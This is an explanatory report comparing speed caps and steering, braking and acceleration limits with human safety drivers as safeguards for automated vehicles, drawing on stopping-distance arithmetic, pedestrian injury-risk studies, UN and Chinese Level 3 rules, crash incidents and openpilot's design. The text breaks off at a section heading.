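# Vehicle speed and dynamics limits versus human safety drivers as safeguards for automated driving

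## What the two safeguards are and how speed and time decide their effect

Automated vehicles make mistakes, and developers and regulators rely on two main safeguards to keep those mistakes from injuring people. A dynamics limit is an enforced cap on the vehicle's speed, acceleration, braking or steering while the automation drives. A safety driver is a trained person in the driver's seat who supervises the automation and takes over when it errs. California's rules of April 2026 use both. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver before it tests without one, with 50,000 miles in each phase for light vehicles. The rules also let the state restrict a fleet's speed when public safety requires it.

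Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb in front of a self-driving car on a city street, and the car does not slow down because its software does not recognise the pedestrian. A speed cap (a dynamics limit on speed alone) gives the pedestrian, or anyone aboard who is watching, more time to act, and it reduces the harm if the car still hits the pedestrian. It does not improve the software's perception. A safety driver can see the pedestrian and brake or steer away, but only if they are looking at the road. The backup driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 was watching a television programme on her phone, according to Gardner Business Media's *SAE updates standards for AV test drivers*.

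A person at the controls is also a safeguard against mechanical and electronic faults. When an assisting system fails in an ordinary car, the driver can still press the brake or turn the wheel. A driverless vehicle has to detect the fault itself and keep enough control to stop. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains that the robotaxi company specifies redundant brakes and steering for this reason.

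### Who is driving and who is watching

SAE International, the engineering society whose definitions California's rules adopt, sorts driving automation into six levels in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Level 0 is no driving automation. A Level 1 feature assists with either steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature with both, while the driver supervises and stays responsible. Here "driver assistance" means Level 2. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language gloss on the standard, counts anyone who is expected to pay attention as still driving. From Level 3 upward, the vehicle has an automated driving system, meaning hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task within stated conditions. A Level 3 user must drive if prompted, to maintain safety. At Level 4, safety no longer depends on that person, but the system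 works only in certain places or conditions. A Level 5 system can reach any destination.

For a Level 2 system, the failure in the example may be a known limitation that the driver is meant to handle. In *Limitations*, comma.ai warns that the lane centring in openpilot, its driver-assistance system, may not steer to avoid pedestrians or children.

A level describes the role that the design assigns to a person, whether or not the person performs it. SAE International gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on. That person is neglecting the role of driver but still has it. The levels also leave out automatic emergency braking, which brakes without the driver when a collision is imminent, because it intervenes only for a moment. A vehicle at any level may have it.

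Five kinds of human role matter for the comparison with dynamics limits.

| Role | What the person must notice | How soon the person must act | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Hazards and automation errors, with no prompt | Immediately | Wheel and pedals |
| Level 2 driver | Hazards and automation errors, with no prompt | Immediately | Wheel and pedals |
| Level 3 user | A request to take over | Within the time the system allows | Wheel and pedals |
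| Safety monitor | Hazards and automation errors, with no prompt | Immediately | A means of stopping the vehicle, perhaps no wheel or pedals |
| Remote assistant | A vehicle's request for help | No fixed time; the vehicle must stay safe while it waits | Advice or a new instruction, sent over a network |

The safety driver and the Level 2 driver have nearly the same task. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a test driver who sits in the driver's seat, monitors the road, supervises the system and can take over immediately. A Level 2 driver must be equally ready to take over, "with or without warning" (Alliance for Automotive Innovation, *Levels of Automation*). They differ in preparation. AVSC's *Best Practice for in-vehicle fallback test driver (safety operator) selection* (2019), an industry guideline, covers selection, basic training, training on the particular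 system and periodic re-evaluation. Someone who buys a car with driver assistance does not have to complete any such programme.

In *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Osyk (2019) ask a developer to show both that the supervisor is alert and responds in time, and that the supervisor manages the failure adequately. A safety driver who sees a pedestrian in time but swerves into oncoming traffic meets only the first requirement.

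A Level 3 user offers much weaker protection in the example. If the software has not recognised the pedestrian, the pedestrian will not trigger a request for a takeover (the change from automated to human control). The safety researcher Philip Koopman (2019) says in a blog post that the safety of Level 3 production cars is likely to depend on the system's ability to detect a risky situation early enough for the person to re-engage. The person is therefore a backup for failures that the system can detect.

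A safety monitor is an employee who rides in the vehicle, often in the passenger seat, and watches without being prompted, but who may only be able to stop the vehicle. The older practice, which Brad Ideas' *Safety Drivers for Robocars* traces to Google, was to send out two people. One sat behind the wheel while the other mostly watched the software, glanced at the road and called out anything urgent.

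Remote assistants are even less able to intervene in an emergency. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for roughly 43 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), so they cannot watch every street. Waymo's agents can prompt a vehicle to move at 2 mph but do not drive it, whereas Tesla has acknowledged that its remote staff occasionally drive at up to 10 mph, according to TechYes' *Robotaxi remote assistance markey investigation waymo tesla* (2026). These powers help free a stranded car but cannot protect a pedestrian two seconds ahead of a moving one.

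### What a limit restricts and where it acts

Dynamics limits work without anyone paying attention. A speed cap limits how fast the vehicle travels. An acceleration limit restricts how quickly it speeds up or slows down or, when applied sideways, how hard it corners. A jerk limit restricts how quickly the acceleration itself changes, measured in metres per second cubed. At a jerk of 1 m/s³, a car takes seven seconds to reach a braking rate of 7 m/s², which is roughly hard braking on a dry road. A limit chosen for a comfortable ride can therefore be dangerous in an emergency if nothing overrides it.

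Engineers can enforce a limit in the planning software, in a separate checking unit or at the actuators, the motors and valves that move the steering and brakes. *Velocity Smoother* describes a planning module in Autoware, an open-source automated driving system. By default, the module plans for at most 20 m/s (45 mph), acceleration of 1.0 m/s² and deceleration of 0.5 m/s², at which a car travelling at 25 mph would need 125 m to stop. The acceleration and jerk limits are soft. The module searches for the speed profile with the lowest total penalty, and its "JerkFiltered" method gives a penalty weight of 100,000 to exceeding the speed limit, 5,000 to exceeding the acceleration limit and 1,000 to exceeding the jerk limit. If the car cannot slow down in time within the acceleration and jerk limits, the planner therefore exceeds them before it exceeds the speed limit.

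A limit inside the planner does not protect against a fault further down the chain. Autoware therefore adds a final gate, which forwards one command from the planner, the emergency handler or an external controller and trims it to absolute limits on speed, acceleration, jerk, steering angle and steering rate. Autoware's *vehicle_cmd_gate* stresses that this is "not a comfort filter" and treats frequent trimming as a sign that the control software needs tuning. The gate also applies a second set of limits while the vehicle changes from manual to automated driving, when a sudden jump in the commands is most likely to surprise someone.

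Other checking units judge an action by its circumstances. Richmond (2020), in *"Certified Control" Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles*, describes a monitor that checks the main controller's argument for why a proposed action is safe before the actuators may carry out the action. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) works through an adaptive cruise control example in which a car at 120 km/h closes on another at 50 km/h, with braking of at most 6 m/s² and a required gap of 10 m. The closing speed is 19.4 m/s, and braking to the speed of the car ahead uses 31.5 m of the gap, so the enforcer has to start braking when about 41.5 m remain. This safeguard is far more precise than a fixed speed cap, but it depends on detecting the car ahead. A cap needs only a reliable speedometer, so it still holds when the software has missed a pedestrian.

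Checks at the actuators are simple and fast. In the research vehicle *ZeloS* (2025), a control unit on each drive module communicates with its motors 1,000 times a second and accepts only an enable signal and a safe-stop signal from the safety unit. Faulty planning software cannot easily bypass hardware at this level, but the hardware has no information about pedestrians or traffic.

Driver-assistance makers also base actuator limits on what a human driver can handle, so that the driver can still act as a safeguard. In *Safety*, comma.ai sets two main requirements for openpilot. The driver must always be able to retake control immediately, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react safely.

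### Stopping distance and energy

How much time the person has depends on speed. The distance a car needs to stop is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t the time that passes before the brakes act and a the deceleration. The term v·t is the distance the car covers at unchanged speed while somebody, or the software, reacts. The term v²/(2a) is the distance it covers while braking. Take a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking of 7 m/s², and compare two speeds common on city roads.

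| | 25 mph (11.2 m/s) | 45 mph (20.1 m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered while reacting | 16.8 m | 30.2 m |
| Distance covered while braking | 8.9 m | 28.9 m |
| Total stopping distance | about 26 m | about 59 m |
| Kinetic energy of a 2,000 kg car | 125 kJ | 405 kJ |

Speed and reaction distance both rise by a factor of 1.8. Braking distance and kinetic energy (½mv² for a car of mass m) rise with the square of the speed, by a factor of 3.2. A speed cap reduces v, which appears in both terms of the stopping-distance formula, while an attentive driver reduces t. A limit on braking reduces a, which lengthens the stop. At 25 mph the reaction accounts for about two thirds of the stopping distance, so a slow response adds substantially to that distance even at low speed.

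The formula assumes that the car holds its speed during the reaction time, but a faulty system may speed up. *Safety enforcement for autonomous vehicles using Asmeta* builds a runtime check from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a mathematical model of safe distances that allows for this by assuming the largest possible acceleration until braking starts. If the car at 25 mph accelerates at 3 m/s² during the 1.5-second reaction time, it needs 38 m to stop instead of 26 m. Limiting acceleration to 1 m/s² reduces this to 29 m, and the limit works even before anyone has noticed the fault.

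### The time budget

The time budget is the time between the first usable sign of a hazard and the last moment at which action can avoid harm. Suppose the pedestrian first becomes visible 40 m ahead. At 25 mph, the car needs 8.9 m to brake to a stop, so it can travel 31.1 m before braking, which gives a time budget of 2.8 seconds. At 45 mph, it needs 28.9 m to stop, which leaves 11.1 m and a time budget of 0.55 seconds.

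A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds stops the car travelling at 25 mph with 14 m to spare, but at 45 mph the same driver hits the pedestrian at about 37 mph. If the driver takes three seconds to react, the slower car brakes to 13 mph before hitting the pedestrian, while the faster car hits the pedestrian at full speed before the driver touches the brake. The 1.5-second reaction time is an assumption, and measured takeover times vary widely.

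A supervisor may also have less time to react than an ordinary driver. A driver brakes on seeing the pedestrian, but a supervisor may wait to see whether the car will brake by itself, as it normally does. At 25 mph, a car that usually slows at a gentle 3 m/s² would begin to brake about 21 m from the pedestrian. The supervisor has clear evidence of an error only when the car fails to brake at that point, which leaves 1.1 seconds to react, less than the assumed reaction time. The supervisor can avoid this by braking early, but would then often intervene when the car did not need it.

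People agree on the arithmetic but draw different conclusions from it. Some would cap speed, so that any mistake leaves more time to react and does less damage, and some would limit how hard the automation can steer, brake and accelerate. Others would rely on a trained human at the controls, or remove that human once the automation has proved reliable. They disagree over how reliably people take over, whether dynamics limits and human supervision support or undermine each other, and when a combination protects better than one strong measure.

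## The case for capping speed

People who favour a speed cap expect some mistakes to get past every other safeguard. Software will sometimes miss a pedestrian, and the person supervising it will sometimes be looking elsewhere. When both happen at once, how badly the pedestrian is hurt depends largely on the car's speed, which an engineer or a regulator can limit in advance.

The case for capping speed comes from road-safety policy. In 1997 Sweden's parliament adopted Vision Zero, which sets a long-term goal of no deaths or serious injuries on the roads. Vision Zero and the Safe System approach, which road agencies in many countries now follow, both hold that people will make mistakes, so those who design roads and vehicles should keep crash forces within what a human body can survive. In a 1999 paper on Vision Zero, Claes Tingvall and Narelle Haworth applied this principle to propose maximum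 speeds of 30 km/h (19 mph) where cars can hit pedestrians, 50 km/h where cars can hit each other side-on and 70 km/h where they can collide head-on. These speeds depend on the type of collision and not on who or what caused it, so they apply directly to automated vehicles.

Advocates also appeal to the hierarchy of controls, which occupational-safety engineers use to rank safeguards. From most to least preferred, the options are removing a hazard, replacing it with a lesser one, blocking it with a physical control, giving people procedures to follow, and giving them protective equipment. An enforced speed cap reduces the hazard itself. A safety driver ranks lower, with the procedures, because the protection depends on a person doing the right thing every time. But the ranking is only a rule of thumb about reliability, and a safety driver who does act can prevent a collision that a cap would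 just have made slower.

A speed cap has the same effect whether the camera is facing low sun, the map is out of date or the software has mistaken a person for a shadow. It also gives the safety driver more time to react, which should make a takeover more likely to succeed. However, a cap in the planning software alone is not enough, because a fault in that software could also disable the cap.

### Injury risk by impact speed

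Researchers agree that pedestrians are far more likely to die at higher impact speeds, but their estimates for a given speed can differ by a factor of three or more. Brian Tefft's 2011 study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity, used 422 pedestrians aged 15 or over whom a car, van, pickup or SUV had hit between 1994 and 1998. Erik Rosén and Ulrich Sander (2009) studied 490 pedestrians of the same ages, 36 of whom died, from a German programme that investigates crashes in depth. They expressed the risk of death as

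P = 1 / (1 + e^(6.9 − 0.090v))

where v is the impact speed in km/h. Hussain and colleagues (2019) pooled 20 studies and found that each extra km/h raises the odds of death by about 11%.

The table gives the impact speed at which the risk reaches each level. The figures for Rosén and Sander follow from their formula, and the 25% figure for Hussain and colleagues follows from the 11% rise in odds.

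| Risk | Severe injury (Tefft) | Death (Tefft) | Death (Rosén and Sander) | Death (Hussain and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 mph | 23 mph | 32 mph | 23 mph |
| 25% | 23 mph | 32 mph | 40 mph | 30 mph |
| 50% | 31 mph | 42 mph | 48 mph | 37 mph |
| 75% | 39 mph | 50 mph | 55 mph | 43 mph |
| 90% | 46 mph | 58 mph | 63 mph | 50 mph |

Older figures were much higher. British safety campaigns long quoted a risk of death of 5% at 20 mph, 45% at 30 mph and 85% at 40 mph, derived from crashes that Ashton and Mackay investigated around Birmingham in the 1970s. Rosén and Sander's formula gives 7% at 30 mph. Most of the gap arises because the early investigations covered too many fatal crashes and too few minor ones, which inflated the apparent risk at every speed. Tefft weighted cases to correct for this, as did Rosén and Sander. Softer car fronts and better emergency care probably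 explain some of the rest.

The newer estimates still differ. Tefft's American sample included pickups and SUVs, and Hussain and colleagues pooled some of the older studies with the recent ones. Tefft also found that a 70-year-old hit at 25 mph faces about the same risk as a 30-year-old hit at 35 mph. All of these studies may overstate the danger of slow impacts, because pedestrians who walk away often don't report the collision.

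The choice of curve matters less when comparing two speeds. In the earlier example with a three-second reaction, the 25 mph car hit the pedestrian at 13 mph, and the 45 mph car hit the pedestrian at full speed. On Rosén and Sander's curve, the risk of death is below 1% at 13 mph and about 40% at 45 mph. On the curve from Hussain and colleagues, it is about 2% at 13 mph and 80% at 45 mph.

If nobody brakes, only the cap limits the impact speed. A pedestrian hit at 25 mph has a 4% risk of death on the lower curve and 12% on the higher one, and Tefft's figures imply a risk of severe injury of around 30%. A 25 mph cap is therefore a large improvement on 45 mph but falls well short of the Vision Zero standard. Even at 30 km/h, the risk of severe injury is between 10% and 25% by Tefft's figures.

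### Low-speed vehicles and shuttles

US safety rules have included a class of low-speed vehicle since 1998, defined as having four wheels, a top speed above 20 mph but no higher than 25 mph, and a maximum loaded weight below 3,000 pounds. These vehicles need lights, mirrors and seat belts, but they do not have to meet the crash-protection standards for ordinary cars. Most states bar them from roads with speed limits above 35 mph.

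The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has accepted the same trade-off for an automated vehicle. In February 2020 it allowed the delivery company Nuro to build a 25 mph vehicle without mirrors or a standard windscreen, since it would carry no people. The trade-off is less attractive for a vehicle that carries people, because the cap protects pedestrians but the occupants give up some protection from other traffic.

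The international standard ISO 22737, published in 2021, covers low-speed automated driving on predefined routes, such as a shuttle between a station and an office park. It applies to systems with a top speed of 32 km/h (20 mph), close to the Vision Zero limit for streets with pedestrians. The route matters as much as the speed cap, because an operator can choose streets where other traffic is also slow.

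Chinese cities are writing similar rules for small driverless vehicles that deliver parcels, clean streets or patrol. Measures that took effect in Yantai in May 2026 combine speed limits with remote safety officers and minimum amounts of testing, according to an unofficial guide, *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026).

### UN Regulation 157

The United Nations rules on automated lane keeping provide the clearest example of a regulator setting a speed cap and then raising it. The rules cover Level 3 systems that keep the car within its lane, and many countries apply them when they approve new cars.

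The first version, set out in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2022), allowed a maximum of 60 km/h as a first step. It also restricted the system to roads that prohibit pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. In practice, a driver could use it in motorway traffic jams.

The revised *UN Regulation No. 157*, in force since 4 January 2023, raised the speed cap to 130 km/h, at which a car has 4.7 times as much kinetic energy as at 60 km/h. It also requires a car that goes faster than 60 km/h to be able to change lanes by itself when the driver fails to respond to a takeover request. In a traffic jam, a car can slow to a stop in its own lane without much danger, but on a fast motorway it may need to reach the hard shoulder, so it must be able to detect vehicles approaching from behind. If its sensors detect nothing behind in a regular lane, the system must assume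 that a vehicle is approaching at the edge of their range, travelling at 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower.

A higher maximum speed also requires sensors with a longer range. The regulation sets a minimum detection range for each speed and assumes braking at 5 m/s². Subtracting the braking distance from that range gives the distance the system can travel before it must brake, and therefore the time it has to react.

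| Maximum speed | Required detection range | Braking distance at 5 m/s² | Time left to react |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 28 m | 1.1 s |
| 80 km/h | 60 m | 49 m | 0.5 s |
| 100 km/h | 90 m | 77 m | 0.5 s |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 130 m | 0.5 s |

Half a second may be enough time for a computer to react, but a person who has been reading needs longer. So above 60 km/h, a driver's quick reaction can do little to help the car stop for an obstacle at the edge of the minimum range. The system must also lower its maximum speed when rain, fog or a slippery road reduces its detection range or braking.

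This kind of limit is much more useful to a motorist than one fixed at 60 km/h, but part of the original argument for a cap no longer applies, because the limit works only if the software correctly interprets the sensor data.

Regulators accepted weaker protection for pedestrians at higher speeds. Up to 60 km/h, the system must avoid hitting a pedestrian who is in clear view and crossing at no more than 5 km/h. Above that speed, it only has to "implement strategies to reduce the potential for a collision". The restriction to motorways makes such encounters rare, but a driver who gets out of a broken-down car can still walk into the lane, and an unbraked impact at 130 km/h would almost certainly be fatal.

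Manufacturers have moved toward the new limit in steps. Mercedes-Benz received German approval for its Drive Pilot system at speeds up to 60 km/h in December 2021. Three years later it received approval for up to 95 km/h, but only in the right-hand lane and behind another vehicle.

### China's Level 3 ceilings

China began with caps on individual models. The industry ministry conditionally approved two cars on 15 December 2025, according to Ma's *China grants first-ever L3 autonomous driving approvals* (2025). The Changan sedan may drive itself at up to 50 km/h in traffic jams on certain expressways in Chongqing, and the Arcfox sedan may do so at up to 80 km/h on certain expressways in Beijing. Both must stay in a single lane. Beijing issued the first three L3 number plates on 23 December, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Issues First Batch of L3 Dedicated License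 Plates* (2025).

The speed ceiling was only one of several restrictions. The news site Huanqiu (2025) reported that only the organisations in the pilot could operate the cars, and private individuals could not buy them. The person in the driver's seat could look away from the road but could not leave the seat, unfasten the seat belt or keep their eyes closed for long. Changan also fitted backup systems for functions such as braking and steering. A good safety record in the pilot would therefore be evidence for all these measures together, not for the speed ceiling alone.

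Work on a second batch of approvals was under way by October 2026, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026). Test permits already allow speeds well above the first two speed caps. On 2 December 2026, the carmaker BYD announced that it had permission to test a Level 3 system at up to 120 km/h (TechNode, *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h*, 2026). The permit covers road testing, not sales. A BYD executive said in October that commercial use could come in 2028.

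China's government published its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and replaces a voluntary standard from 2024. According to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, a briefing for European industry, an automated system must perform at least as safely as a competent, attentive human driver. The briefing lists no speed ceiling among the standard's main requirements. Manufacturers must instead show that the system is safe under the conditions for which they designed it. Xiao and Ge (2026), in *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving*, add that carmakers must submit a safety dossier before launching a model, and that a 17-page appendix sets out its contents.

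Those design conditions could still include a speed limit. A draft revision of China's Road Traffic Safety Law, which *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* summarises, would require manufacturers to prevent anyone from switching on the automation outside its design conditions. If a manufacturer declared a maximum speed of 80 km/h, the car would have to enforce it. But the manufacturer would choose the limit and would have a commercial reason to set it high.

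### Failures at low speed

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her at about 19 mph. It stopped, then began to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the crash for Cruise, with technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, and published its findings in January 2024.

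State regulators allowed Cruise to drive at up to 35 mph, so the cap did not affect the speed of either impact. The moderate speed of the first impact may have helped the woman survive it. No practical speed cap would have prevented the dragging, which happened at jogging pace. The software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and its programmed response was to pull out of traffic. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on without checking. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed their software so that they would stay still after such a collision.

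The first version of UN Regulation 157 required a car to stop after a detectable collision. The Cruise car did stop, but to protect the woman, the rule would also have had to keep it stopped until somebody had looked underneath.

Shuttle incidents show the same weakness at even lower speeds. In Columbus, Ohio, in February 2020, an EasyMile shuttle travelling at about 7 mph made an emergency stop, and a passenger fell from a seat to the floor. An attendant was aboard but had no chance to soften the automatic stop. NHTSA suspended passenger service on 16 EasyMile shuttles in ten states, and the Columbus operator added seat belts. An unbelted person keeps moving at the speed the vehicle had before it braked, so the low speed limited how hard the passenger could hit the interior. However, the sudden braking still caused the fall.

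At the Paralympic village in Tokyo in August 2021, a Toyota e-Palette shuttle hit Aramitsu Kitazono, a judo competitor with a visual impairment, on a pedestrian crossing. Toyota said that the shuttle had stopped at the junction, that an operator aboard had set it moving again, and that it was travelling at 1 or 2 km/h. The shuttle detected him and began to brake, and the operator pressed the emergency brake, but both were too late. A collision at that speed is very unlikely to kill someone who is hit and pushed aside, which is the benefit that advocates of low speed promise. Kitazono had only cuts and bruises, but even these minor injuries made him miss his event. The operator did not prevent the collision either, having judged that it was safe to move.

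In December 2021, a low-speed shuttle made by Local Motors left the road in Whitby, Ontario, and hit a tree, critically injuring its attendant. Police concluded that the attendant had been driving it in manual mode. A cap that applies only while the automation drives gives no protection in manual mode. If a shuttle's structure and seat belts are adequate only at low speed, the cap needs to apply to the human driver as well.

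These four incidents show harms that depend little on speed: a person trapped under the vehicle, a fall inside it, or a frail person knocked over at walking pace. Preventing them requires sensors close to the ground, seat belts, gentler braking or a rule about when the vehicle may move. The incidents do not measure how well speed caps work, because nobody reports the collisions that a slow vehicle avoided, so failures are bound to dominate the public record.

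### The costs of a cap and the replies to them

A slow vehicle can create a hazard for the traffic behind it. In November 2015 a police officer in Mountain View, California, stopped a Google prototype that was doing 24 mph on a road with a 35 mph limit. Google had capped these cars at 25 mph. The evidence that slow drivers crash more often goes back to David Solomon's 1964 study of US rural highways, which found higher crash rates among cars travelling well below or well above the average speed. Later researchers pointed out that some of the slow cars in his data were slowing to turn. Kloeden and colleagues (1997) compared 151 cars in injury crashes with 604 other cars on 60 km/h roads in Adelaide. They found that the risk of an injury crash doubled with every 5 km/h above the limit but did not increase for cars below it.

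Capping an automated car's speed on city streets also shifts some risk from pedestrians to car occupants, who are better protected. If a car travelling at 45 mph runs into the back of an equally heavy automated car travelling at 25 mph, and the two move on together, both end up at 35 mph. Each changes speed by only 10 mph, and the people inside have seat belts and head restraints. A pedestrian hit at 45 mph has no such protection. Motorcyclists coming up behind the slow car are an exception, because they lack that protection too.

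The objection that a slow vehicle endangers the traffic behind it is much stronger on a motorway. A driver at 130 km/h who comes up behind a car at 60 km/h closes the gap at 19 m/s. With a 1.5-second reaction and braking at 7 m/s², that driver needs 56 m to match the slower car's speed, or 85 m if distracted for three seconds. The early 60 km/h and 50 km/h ceilings therefore made sense for traffic jams, when everybody is slow, but would be dangerous on an open motorway. A cap has to suit the speed of the surrounding traffic, and if the safe speed for the software is far below it, the vehicle should not be on that road.

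Driving slowly does not protect a vehicle from other people's mistakes either. On the first day of a public shuttle service in Las Vegas in November 2017, a lorry reversed into a shuttle that had stopped for it. The US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the collision mainly to the lorry driver, who had expected the shuttle to stop further away. It also noted that the attendant was not in a position to take manual control because the hand controller was in a storage compartment.

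Slow vehicles are also less useful. A five-mile trip takes 12 minutes at a steady 25 mph and under 7 minutes at 45 mph. The difference is smaller in a city centre, where traffic lights and queues slow every car. Elsewhere, passengers may prefer to drive themselves, and the cap would not make those trips safer. A cap also limits what a developer can learn. A million miles at 25 mph provide good evidence about how a vehicle behaves at that speed, but much less about 65 mph, where the sensors must detect objects several times further away. Supporters of a cap reply that developers should gather that evidence in stages, on test tracks and in simulation as well as on the road, and that the public should not bear the risk of faster learning.

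For these reasons, a company that starts with a cap will usually want to raise it. The UN ceiling more than doubled in about two years, and China went from approving cars at 50 and 80 km/h to permitting tests at 120 km/h in less than a year. Caps can also come down after a crash, as when Uber limited its cars to 25 mph on resuming tests after the death in Tempe. Better sensors can justify a higher speed, so a rising ceiling does not prove that regulators have given in to commercial pressure. An increase should depend on the company first showing something measurable. The UN regulation partly meets this standard, because a technical service checks on a track that the car detects another road user at the distance the manufacturer declared. The Chinese benchmark of an attentive human driver covers far more of what can go wrong, but it is harder to measure, so its effectiveness will depend heavily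 on how strictly the outside testers apply it.

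## The case for limiting how hard the automation can steer, brake and accelerate

Limits on steering, braking and acceleration make a mistake develop slowly enough for an attentive person to correct it, whereas a speed cap reduces the damage when nobody does. If a car's software suddenly steers left on a motorway for no reason, the tyres can accelerate the car sideways at about 8 m/s² on a dry road, enough to carry it over the lane marking in less than half a second. With a steering limit, the car moves sideways more slowly, and a driver who feels the wheel turn can steer back. Engineers of driver-assistance systems make this case most often, because their cars always have a driver.

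### Controllability

Controllability is how likely it is that the people involved can avoid harm once a given failure has occurred. Engineers who follow ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, rate each possible malfunction for the severity of the injuries, for how often drivers are in a situation where it would matter, and for controllability. A malfunction rates C0 if practically anyone could handle it, C1 if at least 99% of drivers could avoid harm, C2 if at least 90% could, and C3 if fewer could.

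The three ratings set an integrity level from A to D, which determines how rigorously the company must develop and test the system. Unwanted steering at motorway speed could kill, and people often drive on motorways. If the fault is rated C3, the standard requires level D, the strictest. C2 requires level C, and C1 requires level B.

A limit on steering can therefore move a fault from C3 to C2 or C1, which lets the planning software meet a less demanding standard. The limiter has to be very reliable, because the better rating holds only while it works. But a limiter is a short program that compares numbers, so engineers can check it far more thoroughly than a neural network.

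The evidence behind a controllability rating can be weak. An annex to ISO 26262 accepts a test in which all 20 drivers cope as support for a C2 rating. If only 85% of all drivers could cope, a group of 20 would still all succeed about 4% of the time, so the test shows little more than that the true share is above 85%. Showing with the same confidence that 99% can cope, as C1 requires, would take about 300 drivers with no failures, so companies usually rely on expert judgement for C1.

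### The limits in standards and regulations

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set the best-known steering limits in ISO 11270, *Intelligent transport systems — Lane keeping assistance systems (LKAS)* (2014). The standard requires that lane keeping accelerate the car sideways at no more than 3 m/s², and it recommends that the jerk, averaged over half a second, stay within 5 m/s³. The driver must be able to override the system at any time by turning the wheel.

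ISO standards are voluntary, unlike the vehicle regulations administered by UNECE, a UN commission. *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018) covers steering equipment, including lane changes the driver requests with the indicator. *UN Regulation No. 171* (2024) covers Level 2 systems more broadly. Carmakers can set tighter limits. According to *G12 Driver Assistance Systems*, a technical manual for the BMW 7 Series, the car's Lane & Traffic Jam Assistant limits its steering corrections to about 1.5 m/s².

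| Source of the limit | What it covers | Sideways acceleration | Sideways jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 11270 | Lane keeping | 3 m/s² | 5 m/s³ (recommended) |
| UNECE, Regulation 79 | Lane change ordered by the driver | 1 m/s² beyond what the bend requires | 5 m/s³ |
| UNECE, Regulation 171 | Level 2 lane keeping in cars | 3 m/s², with exceptions | 5 m/s³ |
| UNECE, Regulation 171 | Level 2 lane change | 1.5 m/s² beyond what the bend requires, 3.5 m/s² in total | 5 m/s³ |
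| *G12 Driver Assistance Systems* | BMW steering corrections | About 1.5 m/s² | Not given |

Both UN regulations also limit the force a driver needs to apply to the wheel to overrule the system to 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5 kg bag. This matters because a slow drift is of little use to a driver who is too weak to stop it. The Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 90/01*, a draft national standard that reproduces Regulation 79, applies the same limit to corrective and emergency steering.

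The main standard for braking and acceleration is ISO 15622, which covers adaptive cruise control, a system that keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Its limits tighten as speed rises. *Robustness analysis of car-following models for full speed range ACC systems* (2019) gives the braking limit as 5 m/s² at low speed and 3.5 m/s² at high speed, while the acceleration limit falls from 4 to 2 m/s². Cruise control's jerk limits, which restrict how quickly braking may build up, also tighten with speed. *Stress Testing Method for Scenario Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) uses 5 m/s³ below 5 m/s and 2.5 m/s³ above 20 m/s. The current edition of ISO 15622 dates from 2018, and ISO has put a draft replacement to a ballot.

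A braking limit mainly protects the people behind. Suppose two cars are going 30 m/s (67 mph), and the software in the front car brakes for something that is not there. The driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s². If the front car brakes at 3.5 m/s², the gap shrinks by about 8 m before the driver behind has matched its speed. If the front car brakes at 7 m/s², the gap shrinks by 45 m, and any driver following more closely than that hits it. Regulation 171 therefore requires ordinary braking to be manageable for surrounding traffic as well as for the driver. This argument also applies to driverless vehicles, because the person who has to react is in another car.

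### How openpilot enforces its limits

openpilot, which comma.ai sells as an add-on for existing cars, shows how a company can separate the limits from the software that drives. A neural network on the main computer plans the path. Between that computer and the car's own network is a small separate unit called the panda. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* explains the panda's role, which works out as follows.

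1. The driver switches on cruise control, and the panda sets a variable that allows control messages to pass.
2. The main computer sends a command to steer, brake or accelerate.
3. The panda checks the command against fixed limits and blocks it if it falls outside them.
4. The car receives the commands that pass as ordinary driver-assistance messages, so its own built-in limits apply as well.
5. When the driver presses the brake or cancels cruise control, the panda stops passing control messages at once.

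The panda has no information about the road, so it would allow a gentle command to steer into a lorry and block a violent one to steer away from it. Keeping the limits separate from the driving model lets comma.ai state that none of the system's functional safety depends on the neural network, and lets users experiment with new models without changing the limits. According to *Safety*, the company bans anyone who weakens the checks from its servers.

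comma.ai supports the design with a broader claim, that in a Level 2 system "doing nothing is always a safe option". This is true only if the driver is ready to steer. On a bend with a radius of 500 m, a car at 30 m/s needs 1.8 m/s² of sideways acceleration to follow the road. If the steering assistance stops and the driver does nothing, the car runs 0.8 m wide in about 0.9 seconds. ISO 11270 addresses part of this problem by requiring lane-keeping assistance to fade out smoothly when it hands back to the driver.

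### How much time the limits leave

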